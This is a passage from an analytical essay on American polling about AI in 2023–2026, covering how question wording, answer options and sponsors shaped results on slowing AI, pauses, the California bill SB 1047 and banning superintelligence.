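Opinion of AI cooled over this period even as use grew. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. One might have expected opinion to warm, because daily users in the 2025 advocacy survey were keener than others on unrestricted development. Rutgers University's August survey may help explain why it did not. In that survey, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried, compared with half of all Americans, so using AI every day apparently does little to reduce worry.

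By the end of September 2026, after the resignation, Amodei's essay and the reports about rogue agents, 53% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to do more harm than good. The university called this little changed from 55% in March. The share who think AI is moving too fast was also flat between YouGov's poll in early June and AP-NORC's in late September. The September warnings may have made people more afraid of extinction, but they don't seem to have changed the general view of AI, which had already turned negative.

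Other polls also show attitudes towards AI souring. In the Rutgers surveys, anger at AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes cooled this year after two years of improvement. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in that survey believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's, but Gallup asked about AI's effects in general, while Quinnipiac asked about its future effects on people's own lives. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 57% thought AI's downsides outweigh its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

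Polls conflict on how young adults view AI. Gallup found adults under 30 especially negative, with nearly half seeing more harm than good, and the March Quinnipiac University Poll found Gen Z the most pessimistic about jobs. In the May poll by CBS News and YouGov, however, younger people were less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs. The more negative results are probably more accurate, because Gallup and Quinnipiac recruit respondents at random, while opt-in panels such as YouGov's tend to be less reliable for young adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that views lean negative even among younger adults.

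### What nobody has asked

These polls support the campaigners' claims that Americans are worried about AI, want rules even if they slow AI development, and want humans to stay in control. The universities and news organisations that got these results weren't promoting a ban, so the results are hard to attribute to the campaigners' wording.

The claim that Americans want superintelligence prohibited has much less independent support, because pollsters seldom test it. None of the 2026 questions above mentions superintelligence, probably because news organizations poll about what is in the news, which has mostly been jobs, data centers, chatbots and, lately, rogue agents. These polls therefore can't show whether a large majority wants a ban on superintelligence or a majority would accept it under strict rules.

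Evidence that people prefer controllable tools is also hard to find, although a few results are consistent with such a preference. Rutgers University summarizes its respondents as comfortable with AI having a role, "just not letting it make the final call". At least 76% wanted disclosure when AI evaluates workers or students or makes decisions about customers. These questions concern the AI that banks and employers use now, but the respondents' wish for AI that assists people who remain in charge is close to what campaigners mean by tools.

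The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that US adults have mixed views about the implications of AI.

When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Keeping AI under human direction addresses the second fear but does little about the first, because an AI that reliably obeys its users will also obey those who want to hurt people.

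## How wording, answer options and added arguments change the results

Two national polls taken four months apart in 2023 found that 33% and 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI development. Differences in the answer options probably explain most of that gap. In other comparisons from the same year, support for a pause varied by 20 points and the share expecting human extinction varied by 35 points, depending on how pollsters asked. Changes in wording reversed the direction of opinion much less often.

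### The missing middle option

Public First (2023) offered American adults three views in March of what to do "given the potential risks and benefits from advanced AI", while the AI Policy Institute's July question to voters offered two, according to AI Impacts.

| | Public First, March 2023 | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 2,052 adults | 1,001 voters |
| Speed up | 11% | 12% |
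| Continue at around the same pace | 39% | No such option listed |
| Slow down | 33% | 72% |
| Don't know, or neither | 16% | 16% |

Judging by the numbers, the July question also appears to have had no middle option. Public First's "don't know" alone drew 16%, so if voters in July could also have chosen the current pace, surely more than 16% would have picked neither side.

The two columns fit together almost too well. Public First's 39% and 33% add up to exactly 72%, as if everyone who was content with the current pace had switched to "slow down" once their answer disappeared. Many of them might, because slowing down is the less alarming choice for someone who likes things as they are. It's hard to believe that all of them would. Among people who took a side in Public First's poll, three wanted to slow down for every one who wanted to accelerate. If the middle group had split the same way,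 the share for slowing down would have been

33% + ¾ × 39% ≈ 62%

which leaves 10 points for everything else that differed between the polls.

The switch from adults to voters explains little of the gap. Public First broke its answers down by age, sex, race, region, education and party, and the highest figure for slowing down in any group was 43%, among Republicans. Timing may matter more, because shortly after Public First finished its interviews, technology leaders published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and AI risk was in the news for months. But AI Impacts also lists a late March 2023 poll of likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, in which 56% agreed with a message for slowing AI and 35% with a message against. The 56% is 23 points above Public First's figure from the same month, and this poll also has no middle position on record.

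Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 survey that gave an argument for each side and let respondents choose neither. In that survey, 47% supported slowing down, 24% supported speeding up and 29% chose neither. Public First and Verasight both found more support for slowing down than for speeding up, but neither found a majority for slowing down.

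Offering "about right" as an answer affects the headline result less than it used to. In the 2026 polls that included this middle option, at least 60% of respondents still chose "too fast".

### One sentence in three polls

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of the sample, it helps to find a question that several pollsters asked in the same words. In the summer of 2023 there was one. AI scientists and executives had signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and AI Impacts lists three polls that tested it:

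- Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found 59% agreeing and 26% disagreeing.
- YouGov found 55% agreeing and 18% disagreeing.
- The AI Policy Institute found 70% agreeing and 11% disagreeing.

YouGov ran the interviews for both of the last two polls, about six weeks apart, yet the results differ by 15 points. Voters may be more likely to have an opinion than adults in general. The AI Policy Institute also asked whether AI would undermine meaning in people's lives and make them dumber, and if voters saw those questions first, they were probably gloomier when they reached the sentence. The 15-point difference is larger than the 10 points left over in the comparison with Public First, so a 10-point gap between two polls doesn't have to come from the wording of the question.

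Changing the question format made almost no difference. In Rethink Priorities' polling, 59% agreed with the sentence and 58% supported it.

Acquiescence is harder to rule out because it can raise the figures in both formats. The AIMS item opposing regulation, which revealed some yes-saying in 2023, partly corrects for it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI as the average of three seven-point items, two in favor of slowing AI and one against government regulation that slows it. The last item is reverse-scored, so someone who strongly agrees with every item scores 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5 instead of 7. That is still above the midpoint of 4. The paper's measure of support for banning advanced AI has no reversed item, so the same person would score 7 on it.

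### Pausing AI research

Pollsters described the open letter's proposal in different ways. In April 2023, YouGov tested three versions, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Support ranged from 58% to 61% across the versions, and opposition from 19% to 23%.

Rethink Priorities then ran its own version, designed to put less pressure on respondents. It told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly gave the view of others who disagreed. Support for the pause fell to 51%, while 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

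Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the lower support. The opposing argument is unlikely to be the whole reason, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60% support and 21% opposition. The smaller claim about who had signed and the different pool of respondents may also have contributed. Neither organization tested both wordings on random halves of one sample, so we can't tell how much of the 9-point difference comes from each cause.

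The sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. Of 2,523 respondents, 2,444 agreed to take part, answered the questions and passed the attention checks. Prolific's users don't resemble the American population, so Rethink Priorities estimated national opinion using multilevel regression and poststratification.

The method has two steps. First, a statistical model estimates how support varies with age, sex, race, income, education, party, state and the state's 2020 Republican vote. It can then predict support in every combination of these traits, including those with only a handful of respondents, because the model draws on what similar people answered. Second, the researchers weight each prediction by the number of American adults with that combination:

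national support = (*N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + …) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + …)

Here *N* is the number of adults in a group and *p* is the group's predicted support. In a made-up example, the model predicts 60% support among people over 65 and 48% among everyone else. If a fifth of adults are over 65, the estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 48%, or about 50%, even if only one respondent in twenty was over 65.

Like ordinary weighting, this can't correct for a trait that the model leaves out, such as how much time people spend online. When Rethink Priorities weighted the sample in another way that included internet use, the results barely changed. People who rarely used the internet tended to be more concerned about AI, so any excess of heavy internet users in the sample probably didn't exaggerate public concern.

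Rethink Priorities polled again that June, but AI Impacts' entry for the later survey doesn't include the pause question. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least about two to one in every 2023 version of the question.

### Deadlines, scales and descriptions

Answers to questions about extinction are much less stable. In an April 2023 YouGov poll that set no deadline, 44% called it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities set deadlines, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought so within 10 years. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a person could think extinction likely eventually without thinking it likely within 50 years.

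The answer scale may matter as much as the deadline. Public First asked for the risk of extinction in the next hundred years and offered six answer options, of which 1% was the third lowest. The median answer was 1%. When Rethink Priorities asked in June 2023 about the period up to 2100, the median was 15%. AI Impacts argues that people's real estimates must be well below 15%, because they rate several other threats as more serious than AI. Many people may instead have no estimate until somebody asks for one.

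To check whether respondents were hiding their views for fear of looking foolish, Rethink Priorities also asked them to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. This could mean some respondents hid their fears, or that people overestimate how worried others are.

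The most surprising disagreement between polls was over whether AI will do more good or more harm, because the balance of opinion reversed. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected more good and 41% more harm, with most of the rest expecting equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to choose the middle option. Monmouth also described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots.

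### A questionnaire that argues both sides

Pollsters can address weakly held opinions by informing people before asking for their views. The University of Maryland does this in what it calls a policymaking simulation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* prints the full questionnaire that 1,202 adults from opt-in panels completed between July 30 and August 7, 2025.

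The survey took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read what AI is and what it may achieve, including new drugs, earlier detection of tumors and trillions of dollars in economic growth. They then read that some experts fear highly capable and autonomous AI could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others consider this exaggerated. The researchers tried to screen out careless or dishonest respondents with questions such as whether they had won an Olympic gold medal in the past week.

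The first proposal was to test new AI programs before anyone could use them for decisions that significantly affect people, such as granting loans, hiring or covering medical treatment. Respondents rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against. The arguments alternated between the two sides, ending with one against. Respondents then rated how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, and after that said whether they favored or opposed it.

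Each argument for testing convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and each argument against it convinced between 59% and 69%. The most convincing objection was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. After hearing both sides, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

| Proposal | Found each argument for it convincing | Found each argument against it convincing | Favored it |
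|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs before use in important decisions | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% |
| Audit such programs already in use | No separate arguments | No separate arguments | 78% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained an AI, on request | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of people or events) | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% |
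| Negotiate a treaty against weapons that choose to fire by themselves | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% |

These majorities are stronger evidence of support than 80% agreement with a single statement, because respondents had read the case against most of the proposals and often found it persuasive. But everyone got the same briefing, and without a group that skipped it, there is no way to tell whether the arguments changed opinions or by how much. The arguments were also slightly unbalanced. One argument for testing described a real system that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while the arguments against were mostly about principles and costs.

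The final question in Maryland's survey also produced almost no undecided answers. That may partly explain why its 79% support for testing was 20 points higher than in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which had also presented arguments on both sides. When Maryland's respondents rated the proposal, 15% chose 5, labeled "just tolerable", and 70% chose a higher number, so some of the 79% were more willing to accept the rule than eager for it.

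None of the proposals concerned superintelligence, even though the briefing had raised the possibility of uncontrollable AI. The testing proposal works like drug approval, so support for it is good evidence that Americans accept a conditional prohibition after hearing objections. But the tests would check for legal compliance, security, bias and good practice, and would apply to the use of AI rather than its development.

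### Monitoring the most capable systems

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), reports on a survey question that comes closer to superintelligence. In March and April 2025, the RAND Corporation asked 2,000 American adults through its American Life Panel how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, "those that rival or exceed human levels of capability". On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10.

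The question made oversight easy to endorse because it mentioned no downsides and hardly anyone objects to a "responsible entity". It also presupposed that such systems would exist, so someone who wanted them banned and someone who wanted them built quickly under supervision could both answer 10.

Of the same respondents, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, so at least half of the sample (78% + 72% − 100%) thought both goals important. Nobody asked them which they would choose if the two goals conflicted, as opponents of a pause say they do.

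Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above", shown in random order. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who named an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. For each extra point of importance respondents gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing the multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher.

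The paper interprets "none of the above" mainly as no opinion. That may be right for many respondents, but some could have meant that they trusted none of the listed institutions, or that nobody should operate such systems. The list had no option for people who wanted no superhuman AI, although it did have one for people who wanted no oversight.

### Attaching a price to caution

Experiments can be more informative than comparisons between polls because they vary one thing at a time. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

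Each respondent read a balanced summary of AI's benefits and risks, then compared pairs of imaginary regulations for its use in workplaces, policing or warfare. A regulation could aim for innovation or safety, rely on government or technology companies, and operate nationally or internationally. Because people judged many combinations, the researchers could calculate how much each feature added to a regulation's chance of being chosen.

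Safety had the largest effect, with people choosing regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The United States was among the countries with the strongest preference for safety, while in China that preference fell just short of statistical significance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

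Twelve points looks small next to direct questions, such as the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll in which safety beat staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If the researchers drew the features independently, half of the pairs had the same aim on both sides, and in those pairs safety could win only half the time. Let *p* be the share choosing safety when the aims differed:

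½ × 50% + ½ × *p* = 56%

This gives a *p* of 62%, still well below Quinnipiac's result. Respondents in the experiment had other features to think about, and every option was a regulation, so choosing innovation didn't mean leaving AI without rules. The result suggests that people favor safety over innovation but will trade some safety for other things they like in a proposal.

Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test superintelligence, a pause or a ban. No randomized experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how support for a ban changes when people are warned that it would mean falling behind China, waiting longer for medical treatments or accepting slower growth.

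In Maryland's survey, one argument against the weapons treaty was that it would give an advantage to countries and terrorist groups outside it. Sixty percent found this convincing, but 74% still favored the treaty. Sixty percent also found it convincing that testing would hurt innovation and lose some of AI's benefits, but 79% still supported testing. These results suggest that fear of rivals and lost benefits doesn't always overturn support for restrictions. But if superintelligence would deliver what its proponents expect, giving it up would be a much larger sacrifice than giving up weapons that fire on their own.

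An experiment on this wouldn't need an unusually large sample. With 2,000 respondents split into two random groups of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference between them is at most

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 4.4 points

before weighting. An effect like the 25 points that mentioning casualties took from support for the Iraq war would be unmistakable.

### What holds across wordings

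The 2023 polls best show which findings depend on how the question was asked, because pollsters asked about the same few topics in many ways within months of each other. Some findings leaned the same way in every version.

| Finding, 2023 | Narrowest lead | Widest lead |
|---|---|---|
| More people want AI slowed down than sped up | 56% to 35% (Data for Progress) | 82% to 8% (AI Policy Institute, "slowly and deliberately") |
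| More people support a pause than oppose it | 49% to 25% (AI Policy Institute, legally enforced) | 69% to 13% (YouGov, after a message in favor) |
| More people want a federal agency to regulate AI, as the FDA regulates drugs, than don't | 55% to 41% (Monmouth) | 70% to 21% (Rethink Priorities) |

Other claims were true in one version and false in another:

- **A majority wants to slow AI down.** The share ranged from 33% with a middle option to 72% without one.
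- **A majority supports a pause.** This held in most versions, but support for a legally enforced pause was 49%.
- **People expect AI to do more harm than good.** Monmouth found that they did, and Rethink Priorities found the opposite.
- **Many people expect AI to cause human extinction.** The share ranged from 9% to 44%, depending mostly on the deadline and the answer scale.

It is harder to tell how much wording affects opposition to superintelligence. In the three surveys from 2025 and 2026 that measured it directly, opposition was 58%, 64% and 69%, despite different definitions and answer options. This is fairly good evidence that majority opposition doesn't depend on one choice of words. But none of the three surveys mentioned the possible downsides of stopping, so they covered a narrower range of wordings than the 2023 polling on a pause.

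## Who pays for the polls, and whether it shows in the numbers

In 2024, groups that favored an AI safety bill in California published polls showing 59% to 80% support for it, while the state's Chamber of Commerce published one showing 28%. On broader questions, such as whether AI is moving too fast or needs safety rules, campaigners get nearly the same answers as universities and news organizations. It is harder to tell whether the sponsor affects the results on superintelligence, because few organizations other than campaign groups have paid to ask about it.

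### How a sponsor can affect a result

Sponsors probably influence a poll most by choosing its topic, which they can do without any trickery. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted for the technology trade group TechNet, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November and found that 55% were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives. A month later, Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, published a poll in the same format. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 69% of voters agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. Both results can be true, but they leave very different impressions. Readers can check for this by looking for obvious questions that are missing from the full list. TechNet's poll, for example, asked about China repeatedly but never about AI escaping human control.

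Question wording is the easiest thing to check if the sponsor publishes toplines. Useful checks include whether each side gets an argument, who bears the downsides of each option, and whether people could answer "not sure".

Question order also affects the results, and TechNet's poll shows by how much. TechNet asked voters whether they preferred a single national AI policy or 50 states "mandating" their own, and 71% chose the national policy. After a dozen more questions, most of them about the problems with separate state laws, TechNet repeated the original question and 75% chose the national policy. TechNet led its summary with the 75% figure. The one-sided questions raised support for the sponsor's position by 4 points, and the effect might be larger on people who had not already committed to an answer.

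The AI Policy Institute's toplines allow a similar check. Before voters in its June 2026 poll chose between a ban, safety standards and no regulation, two questions had mentioned bioweapons and three had raised control over AI. The institute describes its question order as neutral.

Toplines should give the sample's population, recruitment method and weighting. The number of people who answered each question can also help readers judge the sample. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group that opposes blocking state AI laws, sampled 2,257 likely voters, but only 1,468 answered the last question. The toplines list no filter that would explain the drop, so about a third of the sample may have quit before the end. People who finish a political survey probably care more about politics than those who quit.

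Selective publication is the hardest to detect. YouGov's *Methodology* states that clients can decide whether and how to publish their data. *Policy Support*, one of YouGov's own releases, includes the line "71 questions not reported", so readers at least know how much is missing. Neither TechNet's nor Demand Progress's toplines have such a line.

Hiding whole polls would gain a sponsor less than one might expect. Suppose it asks the same question in five polls of 1,000 people and publishes only the best result. Each poll has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the highest of five random results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true figure:

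1.16 × 1.6 ≈ 1.9 points

That matters only in a close contest. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* describes a 2026 House primary in New York in which rival groups with AI money were spending heavily. Public First Action, which is partly funded by Anthropic (and is not the London pollster Public First), released a poll that put the candidate it supported one point ahead. Nobody could turn a 64% majority into a minority this way. Trying five different wordings and publishing the most favorable result could change the numbers far more.

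### The AI Policy Institute

The AI Policy Institute has supplied much of the polling on bans and safety standards, and it has been open about why it polls. Its August 2023 launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, gives its core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about" AI and is looking for regulation. An organization with that mission has a preferred answer before it polls anyone. The institute also planned to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to use its polls to build relationships with lawmakers.

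Its June 2026 report describes the same work as "independent research and polling". That winter, when the AI Policy Institute published poll results from contested House and Senate races, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network cited "our polling" as a reason to pass AI legislation now.

The institute defends its methods mainly with a validation study. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording and the same target population, and it reports, without giving figures, that the results "tracked closely".

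This is a reasonable test of the institute's panel, but it can't test the wording. One can think of a poll result as a sum:

result = considered opinion + effect of wording + effect of panel

Both polls used the same words, so subtracting one result from the other removes the effect of the wording. The two polls would agree whether the wording added nothing or 30 points.

Comparing the two panels also cannot reveal a flaw that they share. YouGov, too, draws its samples from an opt-in panel. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* describes how a YouGov poll appeared to show that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust, while a Pew survey with random recruitment found very few who did. Both panels could also be prone to yes-saying, the tendency to agree regardless of the question. Pew Research Center (2026) used yes-saying as one measure of data quality when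 it compared ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults.

To test the wording, the institute would need someone who disagrees with it to help write the questions. It did this once, for the California bill. It also publishes results that don't suit the strongest advocates of restriction. For example, 21% preferred a ban to safety standards, and only 55% supported shared international standards after reading objections, including that China might carry on without restrictions. The institute's mission is a reason to read its toplines closely, which readers can do because it publishes them.

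### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's survey

In March 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, accused Blue Rose Research of producing propaganda in its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. Blue Rose is David Shor's polling firm, which also tests political advertisements for their effect on support for Democrats.

The central question asked voters which of two goals should be the government's more important priority as AI grows:

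| Option | Stated cost | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits | "limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit" | 58% |
| Give technology companies incentives to innovate, so that America outcompetes the rest of the world | Companies may "profit while eliminating jobs in the US" | 20% |
| Not sure | | 22% |

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls this a false choice because it assumes that workers and technology companies can gain only at each other's expense. The published wording partly supports the objection. Each option has a benefit and a drawback, but helping workers is presented as bad for company profits and innovation as bad for people's jobs. Most respondents have a job or know somebody who does, and few would mind a technology company earning less. The question doesn't mention higher taxes, slower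 growth or more expensive products.

The question was still less lopsided than ITIF's quotation suggests, because ITIF left out the best argument for the second option, the promise that America would outcompete the rest of the world. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, by contrast, quoted the innovation option in full, including its cost, but left out the cost of helping workers. Readers of either article would have had a poor idea of the choice voters were given.

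ITIF goes too far when it also says we can learn nothing from the result about what people want. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, people rated each goal separately, and protecting workers still came well ahead of promoting innovation. The size of Blue Rose's 38-point lead depends on the question's wording, but workers would probably have come first with different wording too.

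The priming objection is weaker. ITIF says the poll introduces an economy "already rigged for the elite" as an established backdrop and then treats 64% agreement as confirmation. But that phrase comes from Blue Rose's summary slide, which is addressed to readers of the deck. The 64% comes from a survey on December 8 and 9, 2025, three months before the disputed question, and respondents could also say that things are "mostly fair for everyone", as 26% did. Climate Power (2026), a campaign group's deck on data centers, reprints the result with the same December dates. (It labels the columns liberal, moderate and conservative, where Blue Rose has Harris, swing and Trump voters. The percentages for both statements are identical, so one of the decks probably has the wrong labels.)

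The December question therefore can't have primed people who answered in March, unless they took both surveys. Other questions in the March survey might have, since several were about job losses and Blue Rose doesn't publish the order in which it asked them.

ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic, and led with the finding that 69% think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings are on the same slide, and neither is in the opening summary. The same slide also shows that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF presented the 44–41 split as "actual public sentiment" and didn't mention the other result.

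Two of its criticisms are well founded. The deck states that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat", but none of its published questions covers this. One of the advertisements it reproduces also contains an unsourced warning that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. But the advertisement tests measured persuasion, and there's no sign that they produced the percentages about public opinion.

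Blue Rose doesn't appear to have published a reply. ITIF has its own interests in the argument. It says public policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation", and its *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among those that gave it more than $10,000 in the past year. Blue Rose helps Democrats and ITIF takes technology companies' money, which explains why each emphasized what it did but doesn't show whether the question was fair.

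### What the technology industry asks

No technology company or trade group appears to have published a poll on superintelligence. The industry has mostly polled on who should regulate AI, and its opponents have polled on that question too. TechNet finished its interviews on November 24, 2025, the day Demand Progress began its own. The AI Policy Institute asked about the same issue in June 2026.

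| Sponsor | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy, or 50 states mandating their own | 71% to 29% |
| Demand Progress | One national standard with no state additions, or a federal minimum that states may add to | 34% to 53% |
| AI Policy Institute | Bar states from regulating, let them regulate until Congress acts, or let them set their own rules | 16%, 50% and 20% |

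Each sponsor got the majority it wanted, but the results don't conflict. Respondents who wanted a federal minimum with stricter rules in some states couldn't say so in TechNet's poll, and would probably have picked the national policy over 50 separate ones. TechNet's respondents seem open to that arrangement, since 70% agreed with a statement that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns" of their residents.

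The AI Policy Institute concludes from its figures that 70% want states to keep some authority, at least for now. TechNet could instead add the 16% who would bar state rules to the 50% who would allow them until Congress passes a law. That makes 66% who appear willing to let federal law replace state law, which is close to TechNet's own 71%.

TechNet's summary also changed the meaning of one result by dropping the word "national". In the poll, 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and should not set "national security standards" for AI. The summary reported them as agreeing that these authorities should not set "security standards". Plenty of people who think national security is a federal job would still let California require a company to secure its models, so the change turned agreement with a fairly obvious statement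 into support for TechNet's position.

Demand Progress also used favorable questions. It asked whether large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy or not enough, with no option for "about right". 78% said too much and 6% said not enough.

### Rival polls on one California bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 offers the best test of sponsor effects, because supporters and opponents polled on it within weeks of each other. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

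The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and creating liability for catastrophic harm if developers had not taken "appropriate precautions", then gave arguments for and against it. In July, 59% of Californians supported the bill. The institute's *Poll*, conducted on August 4 and 5, reports 65% support.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047, and its pollster began interviewing voters four days later. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), voters first read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The next question described the bill as creating a new state agency and making "small startup companies" pay potentially tens of millions of dollars if they didn't follow "orders from state bureaucrats". Voters also read that such rules could drive companies and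 jobs away. They read no argument for the bill and nothing about safety tests or catastrophic harm, and 28% supported it.

The American Prospect reported that the Chamber gave the result to a political newsletter before it published the wording. A spokeswoman said the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. But the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which excluded most small startups. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

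After criticism of its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI and opposed SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording, which covers safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits, and then presents an argument from each side. The same week, a co-sponsor of the bill paid YouGov to ask voters nationwide whether Newsom should sign it. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) leaves out the exact question.

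| Sponsor, 2024 | Who answered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, in Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |
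| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% | Not reported |

Support was 37 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the AI Policy Institute's poll the previous week. No event in those few days could plausibly explain the gap, and both pollsters interviewed Californian voters online, so nearly all of the difference must come from the questions.

The poll that Ball, an opponent of the bill, helped to write suggests that the Chamber's questions distorted the results more than the institute's did. It found 62% support, which is within 3 points of both of the institute's earlier results and 34 points above the Chamber's. The poll still wasn't perfectly neutral, since the supporters' argument came last and the opponents' argument was about open-source AI and concentration of power, not jobs.

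Supporters' 37-point lead shrank, though, when the same voters chose between the two sides' arguments. 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they also learned which politicians, newspapers, companies and scientists were on each side, the split narrowed to 48% to 33%, a 15-point lead.

Sponsors on the same side can also get very different results. In the institute's July poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill and 34% were unsure. In the co-sponsor's September poll, 80% wanted him to sign it. The populations and dates differ, but the 28-point gap between them is almost as large as the gap between the jointly written poll and the Chamber's.

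### Where the effect is large

The sponsor seems to make little difference to poll results on general attitudes to AI. Blue Rose's deck made a case for public alarm, but it found 57% saying AI is moving too fast, slightly below the 64% that AP-NORC found later in the year. Demand Progress found 86% in favor of requiring developers to meet minimum safety standards and 7% in favor of letting them decide for themselves. The Quinnipiac University Poll found almost the same split, 86% to 9%, in favor of independent safety standards.

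America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, had the opposite worry and warned in 2024 that limiting AI development might let China take the lead. It still reported a similar result, with 66% of Americans preferring policies that limit rapid AI development, though it also reported that mentioning China could soften support for restrictions. The 66% figure is more convincing because it goes against the sponsor's argument.

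The effect is much larger for specific legislation, at more than 30 points for SB 1047. Most people already have some feeling about whether AI is moving too fast, so one question can't change it much. Few have read a state bill, so the pollster's description is often all they know about it.

Many people have a general view of superintelligence before the interview. Blue Rose, which wasn't campaigning for a ban, found that 69% expected smarter-than-human AI to be mostly harmful and 17% mostly beneficial, so campaigners' wording probably didn't create the worry. But a ban resembles SB 1047 in that most people have never considered what it would involve. If a hostile description reduced support for a ban by the same 34 points, the 64% who would not build superhuman AI now would fall to 30%. The real effect could easily be smaller, since superintelligence may alarm people more than a state bill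 reassures them, but no opponent of a ban has published a poll that would show it.

A jointly written poll would be more useful than a hostile one. The AI Policy Institute and Ball needed only about a thousand respondents and two days of interviews for theirs, and a campaigner and an AI company could run a similar poll on banning superintelligence.

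## How much voters care, and whether it affects their votes

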